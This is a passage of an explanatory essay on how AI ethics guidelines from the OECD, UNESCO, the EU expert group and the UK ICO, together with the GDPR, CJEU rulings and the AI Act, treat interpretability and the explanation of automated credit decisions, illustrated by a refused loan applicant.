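# Interpretability requirements in AI ethics guidelines and whether interpretable models meet them

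## What interpretability, explanation and accountability mean

In AI ethics guidelines, governments, companies and civil society groups set out how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, counts transparency among the principles these guidelines cite most often, and many of them also call for explainability. Some computer scientists argue that the surest way to comply is to use models simple enough for people to read directly. Judging that argument requires saying which meaning of "explain" is intended, because the word can have several even in a small case.

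Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications. The bank's developers fitted the model to the records of past borrowers, and it estimates how likely each new applicant is to default (fail to repay). The bank automatically refuses any application whose estimated risk is above a certain level. It refuses one applicant, who asks why.

### Four people who want an answer

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a guide to explanation methods from IBM Research, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) suppose that an applicant who is refused a loan wants the main reasons and some idea of what would reverse the decision. A common way to answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed less on credit cards. That helps with recourse, meaning what a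 person can change about their situation to get a different decision next time. It helps much less with contesting, which means arguing that the decision was wrong and that the bank should reverse it. If an applicant's file contains someone else's unpaid bill, being told to pay the bill does not help the applicant show that the file is wrong.

To help the loan officer decide whether to endorse the model's recommendation, Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer past applicants who resembled the current one and got the same result. The bank's developers can also use such comparisons, along with information about where the model's estimates are unreliable, but the applicant cannot. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a study of explanations for loan denials, discusses the explanation that a lender refused person A because A's profile resembled that of person B, whom it also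 refused. This may help a developer check the model, but it gives person A nothing to act on.

A regulator is less interested in any single refusal than in whether the system as a whole complies with the law. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, add that a regulator may ask how a model will behave on data unlike any in its training set. They used machine learning to estimate default risk from records of 6 million UK mortgages, and compared the result with a simple linear model. In the linear model, the effect of the interest rate is a straight line, which anyone can extend to a rate outside the data, such as 10%. The machine learning model has no such line, so nobody knows its output at that rate until someone tests it. Supervisors and auditors also need more technical detail than customers do, according to guidance for insurance supervisors cited in *Managing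 explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025).

### Interpretable models, opaque models and secrecy

An interpretable model is one whose developers have restricted its form so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. Some writers call such a model interpretable by design. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives examples of these restrictions, including a limit on the number of factors and a requirement that the output never fall as a given factor rises. For a lender, the second might mean that an extra missed payment can never lower the estimated risk. In Rudin's view, what counts as interpretable depends on the field and comes in degrees. At one end, a person can see how all the variables act together, and at the other, the model obeys a single light constraint.

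An opaque model is one that outsiders cannot follow. Accounting for one of its outputs requires a separate method, applied after training, that produces a post-hoc explanation. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computes. An explanation can match the model's outputs without being faithful. As Rudin points out, it can reproduce the predictions quite well while citing factors the model never uses, if those factors are correlated with ones it does use.

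A model may be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to follow, as a large neural network is, because its owner keeps it secret, or both. Rudin's example of secrecy without much complexity is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation indicates that people could understand the model if the company that owns it released it, but the company treats it as a trade secret.

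Outsiders can analyse a complicated model piece by piece if it is public, because they know its form and which variables it uses. If a model is secret, they may not even be able to run a test case, no matter how simple the model is. A company that wants to keep its model secret also has a reason to make it more complex, because competitors can easily reconstruct a very short formula.

To the refused applicant, a one-page scoring sheet that the bank keeps secret is as opaque as a neural network, even though the bank's own staff can read the sheet and nobody can read the network. Whether a model is readable depends on who is reading it, which is presumably why *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, lists technical illiteracy as a form of opacity alongside secrecy and the nature of the algorithms. Published code does not help an applicant who cannot read code. The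 bank can also be an outsider if it buys its scores. It is then only the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, and the secret belongs to the provider that built the system.

Choosing an interpretable model by itself therefore deals only with complexity, and whether to show the model to anyone is a separate decision.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

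Even when a model is not secret, saying that "people can follow it" is vague. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three properties that could make a model transparent.

Simulatability is the strictest of these notions. A model has it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training) and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, and Lipton notes that a model can be large even when a single prediction takes little work. For example, a full decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, has 1,024 possible endings if it is ten questions deep, but any one application passes through only ten questions. An applicant could check their own path quickly, while a regulator who needs to check every path would have much more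 work.

Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive meaning. A decision tree that splits applicants by whether they missed a payment in the past year is decomposable, but a formula over anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not, even if it is short. Lipton also warns against taking these meanings at face value. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A lender could misread the weight on the number of credit cards in the same way.

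Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Such a guarantee matters to a bank that retrains its model every month, but hardly matters to an applicant the bank has just refused.

No family of models has all three properties automatically. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one built on heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A guideline that only told banks to use decision trees would therefore not ensure that their models were interpretable.

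Later work uses the same three terms, but sometimes with different meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used taxonomy, nests them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is false under Lipton's definitions. Anyone can add up three inputs labelled V1, V2 and V3 without knowing what they stand for, but a model with such inputs is not decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny, a definition that does not cover training. It also calls interpretability ill-defined, as Lipton did ten years earlier.

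### One refusal, the whole model and the bank behind it

Explanations can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model as a whole. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) is a study of experts' views on explanations of loan rejections under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The experts preferred local explanations, which they found clearer and more intuitive.

A local explanation usually depends on a comparison, so it is less definite than it looks. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an applicant whose leading reason for a poor score changes when the analyst picks different credit profiles for comparison, even though the applicant's record and the model stay the same. US rules on refusal notices allow more than one comparison. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation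 Faithfulness* (2026), the official interpretation offers two sample methods for selecting reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore truthfully give the same person different reasons.

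Local explanations also do not readily add up to an understanding of the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most methods then available were at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". Combining explanations can lose detail. In the mortgage study, Jung and Bracke averaged thousands of individual explanations to find the main drivers of default risk, and by that measure the simple model and the machine learning model looked much alike, with few exceptions. But when they plotted risk against the interest rate, the simple model gave a straight line and the machine learning model gave a messy scatter of dots. A manager who saw only the list of drivers would have missed this difference.

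The gap exists for interpretable models too. Rudin describes a set of rules for refusing loans that might contain hundreds of clauses. A refused applicant needs to see only one clause that applies, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of accounts in arrears. That clause is a complete and perfectly faithful reason for the refusal, but the applicant learns nothing from it about how the bank treats anyone else.

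Local and global explanations describe the model, but many questions an applicant or regulator might ask are about the bank: which past borrowers' data it used to train the model, who tested the model and on whom, who set the cut-off, and who can overrule it. Mittelstadt distinguishes questions about how a model works from questions about design, testing and governance, and treats traceability separately. Traceability concerns the records someone needs to investigate a decision afterwards, which a readable model does not supply. If the bank failed to save the figures it fed into the model on the day of the refusal, nobody can recalculate the score. Course material from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, describes a "responsibility explanation", which covers information that a scoring formula does not contain, such as who is accountable at each stage of a system's design and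 use, and whom to contact for a human review.

### An unsettled vocabulary

Guidelines and papers use these words differently. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. Mittelstadt uses it to mean information about the people and processes around the model, and explicitly excludes how the model functions. A 2021 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, uses it for whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues give the broadest and most useful definition, which is making information about a system available for scrutiny, including how its makers developed, trained and deployed it. They add that the information need not be easy to understand. A bank could therefore be transparent in this sense by publishing its source code, even if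 its applicants learned nothing from it.

Definitions of "explainability" also vary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that US regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as enabling the people affected to understand an outcome through easily understood information. A technical specification might meet the US definition but not the OECD's. In *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) found that some authors count post-hoc explanations as "interpretability", while others reserve the word for models whose internal workings people can understand. Whether a rule requiring interpretability permits an opaque model with an explanation tool therefore depends on which definition the reader uses.

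Beaudouin and colleagues think these differences matter only as a sign that there is no consensus. That may be right for researchers, but a bank that has to show compliance needs to know which meaning applies.

Accountability, unlike all of these, is a relation in which an organisation must justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability as one input to accountability, together with traceability and the possibility of an audit, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "accountable and transparent" separately from "explainable and interpretable". This separation makes sense because a bank could send every refused applicant a flawless explanation and still not have to justify its conduct to anyone, while a court could hold a bank liable for refusals that no one can explain.

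Credit researchers have run into the same distinction. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a scorecard that gives only some borrowers a fully explainable decision. It warns lenders that deploying such a scorecard will not by itself satisfy a regulator who takes auditability seriously. It identifies legal review, internal sign-off and fixing the problems an audit finds as the main burden, and computing as a minor expense. Because the scorecard is only partly interpretable, this warning leaves open whether a bank would meet the guidelines if it replaced its model with one that anyone could read.

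## What the ethics guidelines ask for

The best-known survey of AI ethics guidelines shows how unclear their requirements are. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them, followed by fairness in 68, and responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each. No principle appeared in all 84.

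### What the counts measure

The three researchers got these figures by coding the documents and grouping the codes under eleven principles. The transparency group contains eight codes: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". The 73 would therefore include a company that promised only to disclose where it uses AI, as well as a regulator that wanted reasons for every decision. The codes for challenging a decision and obtaining redress are in the fairness group, and accountability and liability come under responsibility. So the figure of 73 doesn't show how many documents ask for explanations of decisions, let alone how many ask for interpretable models.

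Jobin and colleagues found wide disagreement among issuers who called for transparency. Those who wanted more disclosure differed on what organisations should disclose: that they use AI, their source code, how they use data, the system's limitations, or who is responsible for it. Their reasons also differed. Most saw transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, while others mentioned legal benefits, public trust or democracy. One document rejected the idea that people must understand AI to trust it, and instead proposed making sure that AI meets public expectations.

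The proposed remedies varied with who issued the guidelines. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, and proposals for technical solutions mostly from the private sector. This is unsurprising, since an audit gives outsiders access while a technical tool leaves the company in control. But the evidence is thin, because the review cites only ten documents for audits and six for technical solutions.

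The sample also leans towards the United States, with 20 documents, and the United Kingdom, with 14, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. A larger review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* by Corrêa and colleagues (2023), covered 200 documents and again found transparency to be the most common principle. Its transparency category also includes auditability, so it is no better a guide to how many issuers want a model that people can read. Finding that out requires looking at the wording of individual texts.

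### Four influential texts

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* is the oldest of the four texts examined here. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body set up by the European Commission, published it on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Six weeks later, ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first standard on AI agreed between governments. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the Recommendation's principles in May 2024.

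The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. It is much longer than the OECD's recommendation, and much of it consists of recommendations to governments.

The fourth text, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, is British and more practical. The Alan Turing Institute wrote it with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, for organisations that use AI to make decisions about individuals, such as the bank in the loan example. They published it in May 2020, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which introduces a workbook based on it.

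None of the four guidelines is binding. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to carry out, and UNESCO's members apply its recommendation voluntarily. The ICO's *Part 2* describes the British guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. But the ICO enforces the data protection law behind the guidance, so a British bank would be unwise to ignore it. That law has changed since 2020, and the ICO now notes on the guidance that the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are in force.

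### The six demands

The four texts set out six separate demands under headings such as "transparency" and "accountability". The OECD and UNESCO place most of them on "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in building or running a system. The table divides the work between the provider and the deployer according to which can do it.

| Demand | Who owes it | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
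| Notice that AI is used | The deployer, and the provider if the system deals with people directly | People who use the system or are subject to its decisions | The fact that AI is involved |
| Information about the system | Provider and deployer | Users, affected people and the public | Its purpose, data, abilities and limits |
| Traceability | Provider and deployer, each for its own stage | Whoever investigates, seldom named | Records of data, processes and decisions |
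| Explanation of an outcome | The deployer, with the provider's help | The person affected | What led to one particular output |
| Means to contest it | The deployer, with governments providing remedies | The person adversely affected | A decision that may be wrong |
| An answerable party | Every organisation involved, according to its role | Affected people, regulators and courts | The system and the organisation's own conduct |

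All four texts contain each of the six in some form, but the differences in wording would matter to a refused applicant.

The OECD asks AI actors to make people aware of their interactions with AI systems, including at work, and the EU group wrote of a right to know that one is interacting with an AI system. This wording suits a chatbot better than a loan application, because an applicant who fills in a web form interacts with the form, and a bank could argue that the duty does not cover the scoring model behind it. UNESCO avoids this problem by saying that people should know whenever an algorithm makes or informs a decision. The ICO's *The principles to follow* is stricter about timing and asks organisations to tell people about a specific AI-enabled decision before making it. Under that wording, the bank would have to mention the scoring on the application form, because the refusal letter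 would be too late.

The most recent official text also concerns notice. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) announced draft guidance, published in May 2026, on duties under the EU's AI Act. From August 2026, the Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system or seeing certain AI-generated content. The Commission thus still uses interaction with AI as a test for when notice is due, and this kind of duty does not require telling people why they were refused something.

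The guidelines also ask for information about the system, which is a broader and vaguer demand. The OECD wants AI actors to foster a general understanding of AI systems, including what they can and cannot do, and the EU group mentions a system's level of accuracy. The ICO asks more specifically for where the training data came from and how the organisation checked its quality. For systems that seriously threaten human rights, UNESCO says transparency may require sharing code or datasets. A bank could supply most of this information without looking inside its model.

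The OECD's 2024 revision of its principles expanded traceability and moved it to the principle of accountability, which the OECD called the most appropriate place for it. The clause covers datasets, processes and decisions throughout a system's life so that people can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries, but it does not specify who may inquire. The EU group asked developers to document how they gathered and labelled data, which algorithms they used and what the system decided, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. The ICO's *Task 3*, the part of the British guidance on choosing and building a model, adds a record of every update and how it changed the model's outputs. If a bank refused an applicant, this record could show whether the bank had changed the model between two applications.

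The texts diverge most on explaining an outcome. The EU group says people should be able to demand a suitable explanation, adapted to their expertise, whenever a system significantly affects their lives. UNESCO states the duty in two ways. In the first, people may request explanatory information and should be able to access the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms. In the second, the explanation should come automatically with the decision, unless the effect is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. A bank might call a loan refusal reversible because the applicant can apply again next month, but an applicant who has just lost a house purchase would disagree.

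The ICO wants explanations to be truthful and meaningful, and describes their content in more detail than the other guidelines do. An organisation should know which inputs played a significant role and how, and be able to apply the statistical results to the individual's circumstances. It should also turn the technical reasoning into understandable reasons that the individual, or a representative, can evaluate. Telling a loan applicant "Your score was 540" would not meet the last requirement, nor would a list of ten weighted factors if the applicant cannot tell whether the bank had good grounds for using them.

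The four texts differ in the practical provisions they make for contesting a decision. The OECD asks only for information that enables people to challenge an output, and does not ask anyone to receive the challenge. The ICO adds a "designated and capable" human contact for queries and challenges. UNESCO says this contact should also be able to review and correct the decision. This is the strongest such clause in the four texts, because an employee who can only repeat the model's reasons cannot help an applicant whose file contains another person's debt. The EU group asked for accessible ways to obtain redress when a system has an unjust adverse effect, but gave less detail.

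The demand for an answerable party is the hardest to define, in these four texts as in other guidelines. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines rarely define responsibility or accountability and name very different actors as accountable, including developers, designers, institutions and "industry". The OECD holds AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems according to their roles. If a bank buys its credit scores from another company, this does not settle which of the two must answer for a wrong score. The OECD also names no body to which AI actors must answer and no consequence if they fail, so its principle falls short of accountability in the sense used here.

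UNESCO says it should always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and that governments should not give AI systems legal personality. It also wants governments to investigate harms, enforce the rules and clarify who is liable. According to the ICO, an organisation is answerable to others within it, to outside bodies such as regulators, and to the individuals it makes decisions about. In *Task 1*, its guidance on which explanations to prioritise, the ICO ranks the explanation of who is responsible alongside the explanation of how the system reached its result. An applicant who is refused should therefore learn who is responsible as well as what went into the score. The EU group relied more on outside scrutiny and wanted independent auditors to be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights.

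### Qualifiers and fallbacks

Each of these demands comes with conditions, and the tightest ones apply to the explanation of outcomes.

Under the current OECD text, AI actors should provide plain information about the data, factors, processes "and/or" logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". The 2019 version asked them to enable affected people to understand an outcome, and to enable those adversely affected to challenge it based on plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 revision moved the plain information from the clause on challenging an outcome to the clause on understanding it, and added the condition. The OECD describes the change as clarifying what information AI actors should provide. The revision did add the sources of the data to the list, but it also weakened the duty.

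The OECD's revision was partly a response to generative AI, which may explain why it asks for explanatory information only where this is feasible and useful. A short list of factors is a more sensible way to explain a credit score than a paragraph written by a chatbot. But the condition also applies to credit scores, and the OECD does not define "feasible" or "useful". A bank could make an explanation infeasible by choosing a model that nobody can follow, and the clause does not require it to choose a different one. The clause also does not specify whether the information must be useful to the applicant or to the bank.

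The clause on challenging an output has no such condition of its own. AI actors should provide information that enables people to challenge an output, subject only to the general condition that the information fit the context and the state of the art. This may partly make up for the weakness of the other clause, because a bank that cannot identify the factors behind a refusal will struggle to help anyone challenge it. A bank could still argue that a copy of the applicant's data is enough. That would help an applicant whose data contain a mistake, but not one whose correct data the model has treated unreasonably.

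The EU group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. It called such models black boxes and said they may need other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation is needed depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

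Suppose the bank relies on this fallback by keeping full records, allowing an audit and publishing the model's error rate. The auditor may well find that the model treats some kinds of applicants badly, but the refused applicant still won't know why the bank refused them. The group wrote that people cannot properly contest a decision without this kind of information, so by its own reasoning the fallback denies the applicant both an explanation and a fair chance to contest the decision.

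The guidelines do not define "not always possible", and who can use the fallback depends on what it means. It could mean that nobody can explain the model the bank has chosen, in which case any developer can qualify by building a model too complicated to explain. Or it could mean that no explainable model would do the job adequately, in which case a bank that could predict defaults equally well with an interpretable model would not qualify. The second reading fits the group's purpose better.

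UNESCO says that transparency and explainability should suit a system's context and impact, and may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security. It says governments should consider what is feasible for each system when they set requirements, but its clause on access to the reasons for a decision has no feasibility condition. UNESCO also notes that a lack of transparency can undermine people's ability to challenge decisions, and that this limits the areas in which such systems can legally be used. The EU group would let an unexplainable system operate under closer supervision, whereas UNESCO suggests that such a system should not be used at all in some areas, though it does not list them.

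### Whether any of the texts requires an interpretable model

The OECD's guideline does not require models to be interpretable. Its clauses concern the information people receive, and an organisation may produce that information by any method, including a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model.

The EU group's guidelines cannot require interpretable models either, since they include provisions for black boxes. But they encourage their use through a trial checklist at the end, which includes a question about whether developers looked into using the simplest and most interpretable model possible for the application. Developers have to consider the question, but they can answer no and still follow the guidelines.

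UNESCO's text is harder to classify. It says AI actors "should commit to ensuring that the algorithms developed are explainable", and explainability includes understanding how each algorithmic building block works and contributes to the outcome. Taken literally, this resembles what Lipton calls decomposability, and most neural networks would fail it. But UNESCO then says only that outcomes, and the steps leading to them, "should aim to be understandable and traceable, appropriate to the context", which is too weak to prohibit anything. UNESCO also wants organisations to justify their choice of AI method, which should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and have rigorous scientific foundations. Interpretability is not on that list, although a bank might find it hard to show that a model is appropriate if it cannot explain how the model works.

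The British guidance comes closest to requiring interpretable models. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises organisations to use standard interpretable techniques, such as decision trees, rule lists and logistic regression, when they are possible and suit the application. Starting with a black box may be inappropriate and may waste effort, because some interpretable models perform very well and need no extra tools to explain them. Careful data preparation and repeated refinement can make these models more accurate. The advice also covers systems that an organisation buys, so a bank, for example, should ask its vendor whether an interpretable model would be possible and suitable.

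The preference for interpretable models is stronger for some kinds of data. An organisation that processes social or demographic data, which the ICO takes to include measurements of human behaviour, should prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes because of the risk of bias and discrimination. The same applies to unconventional data, such as phone sensor readings or social media posts, used in decisions about individuals. A lender that feeds location data into a credit score should also record what the data are supposed to indicate about the borrower. Complex models may be more suitable for biological or physical data, for example in predicting protein structures.

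According to the ICO, the standards for justifying credit and loan decisions "largely dictate" the use of systems that are fully transparent and easy to understand. This is the closest any of the four texts comes to specifying which kind of model the bank should use. But the ICO is describing what the financial sector already expects, as an example of how the field of use should shape the choice of model, and "largely" leaves room for exceptions.

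The guidance also allows an organisation to use black boxes more generally if it has thoroughly considered the risks in advance, if its use case and resources allow it to do so responsibly, and if additional tools can explain the results well enough for the setting. Those tools must give the people affected meaningful information about the reasons for an outcome, and the organisation should make clear that they do not give a full picture of the model. It should also record how it chose a black box. The ICO regards black boxes as a natural choice for recognising speech or classifying images, where the most effective methods are likely to be opaque. A bank that scores loan applications from payment histories would find it much harder to justify using one.

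The guidance is firmer in its main text than in its checklist. The main text tells organisations that use social or demographic data to avoid black boxes, while the checklist at the top of the same page asks them only to confirm that they "have considered the need to choose a more interpretable model". A bank could tick that box after considering the matter briefly and still buy a neural network.

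A bank that follows the advice may still use an opaque model. The ICO found that some banks and insurers choose interpretable models for decisions about customers but train opaque "challenger" models on the same data. They use these as a benchmark, or to select and combine inputs for the interpretable model. For instance, a bank might learn from a challenger that a certain combination of account age and spending pattern predicts default, and add that combination to its scorecard as a single input. The scorecard would still be short enough to read, but the applicant or the loan officer might not understand the new input. The ICO therefore wants the bank to document the process, justify any such input and record what it represents. If the challenger's results influence decisions in any way, the bank should hold it to the same standards of explanation as the main model.

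The ICO's guidance also classifies eleven common techniques as broadly interpretable, including linear regression and single decision trees, and four as broadly black box, including neural networks and random forests (which combine the results of many decision trees). Like Lipton, the ICO adds that whether linear regression and single decision trees count as interpretable depends on how many inputs the model has.

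## What the law requires to be explained

None of the four guidelines is binding, but several of their demands are also legal duties in the European Union. The oldest of these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR places them on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data.

### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

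Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people about fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request the same information. Under Article 22, a controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must let a refused applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

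These articles cover three of the six demands: notice, information about the system and means to contest. Article 22 does not list an explanation of the outcome among its safeguards. Only recital 71, which is part of the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they don't create duties by themselves.

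Scholars have long disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, argued that people could learn how a system worked in general, but had no right to know why it had reached a particular decision about them. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. For an applicant refused credit, the dispute is over whether they are entitled to the reason for the refusal or only to a general account of credit scoring. According to *The explanation dialogues*, France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to explanation into their national laws.

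### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Yet the score that the agency disclosed to CK suggested that her credit was very good. The agency explained only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data.

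The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from saying more, and lost in October 2019. But when CK tried to have the ruling enforced, Vienna's city council decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then sued the council, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose.

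The expert said the agency should give CK the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which everyone receives the same value. With these, she could have recalculated her score. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it was telling the truth.

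The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much. The CJEU began by comparing translations of "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "important" in the Polish. It concluded that all of these meanings apply together. It then found that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do this properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

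The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to access and easy to understand, and must show the person which of their data the system used.

Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this duty. The CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. If the bank sent the refused applicant only its source code, it would be transparent in Beaudouin and colleagues' sense but would still break the law. The ruling does not forbid disclosing a formula, and it leaves open whether one short enough for the applicant to follow, such as a five-line scorecard, could be a sufficient explanation by itself. The objection to complex formulas would not apply to such a formula.

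The court also held that the controller must provide an explanation even if the system is complex. A bank that told a European court that nobody can explain its neural network would therefore be admitting that it had not complied. EU law is stricter on this point than the OECD's "feasible and useful" condition and the EU expert group's fallback for black boxes.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could, for example, accept as adequate an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Even banks with opaque models can produce one by changing the inputs and running the model again, without knowing how it works.

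It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the judgment. The court wanted people to understand the procedure "actually applied", but a counterfactual explanation can be true without describing any procedure. The court also said the main purpose of the explanation is to help people contest decisions, whereas counterfactual explanations are better suited to recourse. However, the court did not say that a counterfactual explanation is always enough. It left the national court to decide whether one would be enough, and only for profiling of the kind CK had experienced.

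An applicant whose file contains someone else's unpaid bill has a separate remedy. The CJEU pointed out that people can check their data under the general right of access in Article 15, which entitles them to a copy. The applicant should therefore ask for the file as well as the explanation, since an accurate account of how the bank used the data might not reveal that the data were wrong. CK was also entitled to see the credit profile that the agency had produced for the phone company, and to have the agency explain why it differed from the favourable score she had received.

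### Trade secrets and bought scores

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The person may end up seeing very little, but trade secrecy cannot justify withholding everything.

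This matters for models that are opaque only because they are secret. The company no longer makes the final decision on what to withhold, and an official can look at the model even if the applicant cannot. But the procedure helps only people willing to pursue a complaint. CK won her case in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency owed her.

CK's case also raised the question of who should provide the explanation, since the phone company had refused her but the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU had paused her case while it decided SCHUFA Holding (C-634/21), which concerned Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

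In December 2023, the court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender would not know the logic behind the score and the agency would say that it had decided nothing. If a bank buys its scores, the agency may therefore have to give the applicant an explanation even though it never dealt with them. The bank may also have to explain its own part of the process, such as the cut-off below which it refuses everyone.

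### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without meaningful human involvement. The SCHUFA ruling widened their scope, but a lending decision may still fall outside them if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence. Two newer EU laws also apply to such a decision.

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, involving a human in the decision does not change this classification. A bank could not avoid the classification by having an officer approve every credit refusal.

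Article 13 of the Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply clear instructions for use. The provider owes these duties to the bank, and the applicant cannot demand anything under this article.

Article 86 gives applicants their own right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's consolidated text in *Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of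 the decision.

Article 86 would cover the loan officer's decision, but the applicant might learn less about the model than under the GDPR. An explanation of the system's "role" could be that the officer treated the score as one of four factors. The article does not specify whether the "main elements" of the decision include the reasons for the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which campaigned for this right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The CJEU interpreted the GDPR the same way, but Article 86 does not mention contesting a decision.

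Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. In consumer lending, another law may limit its effect further.

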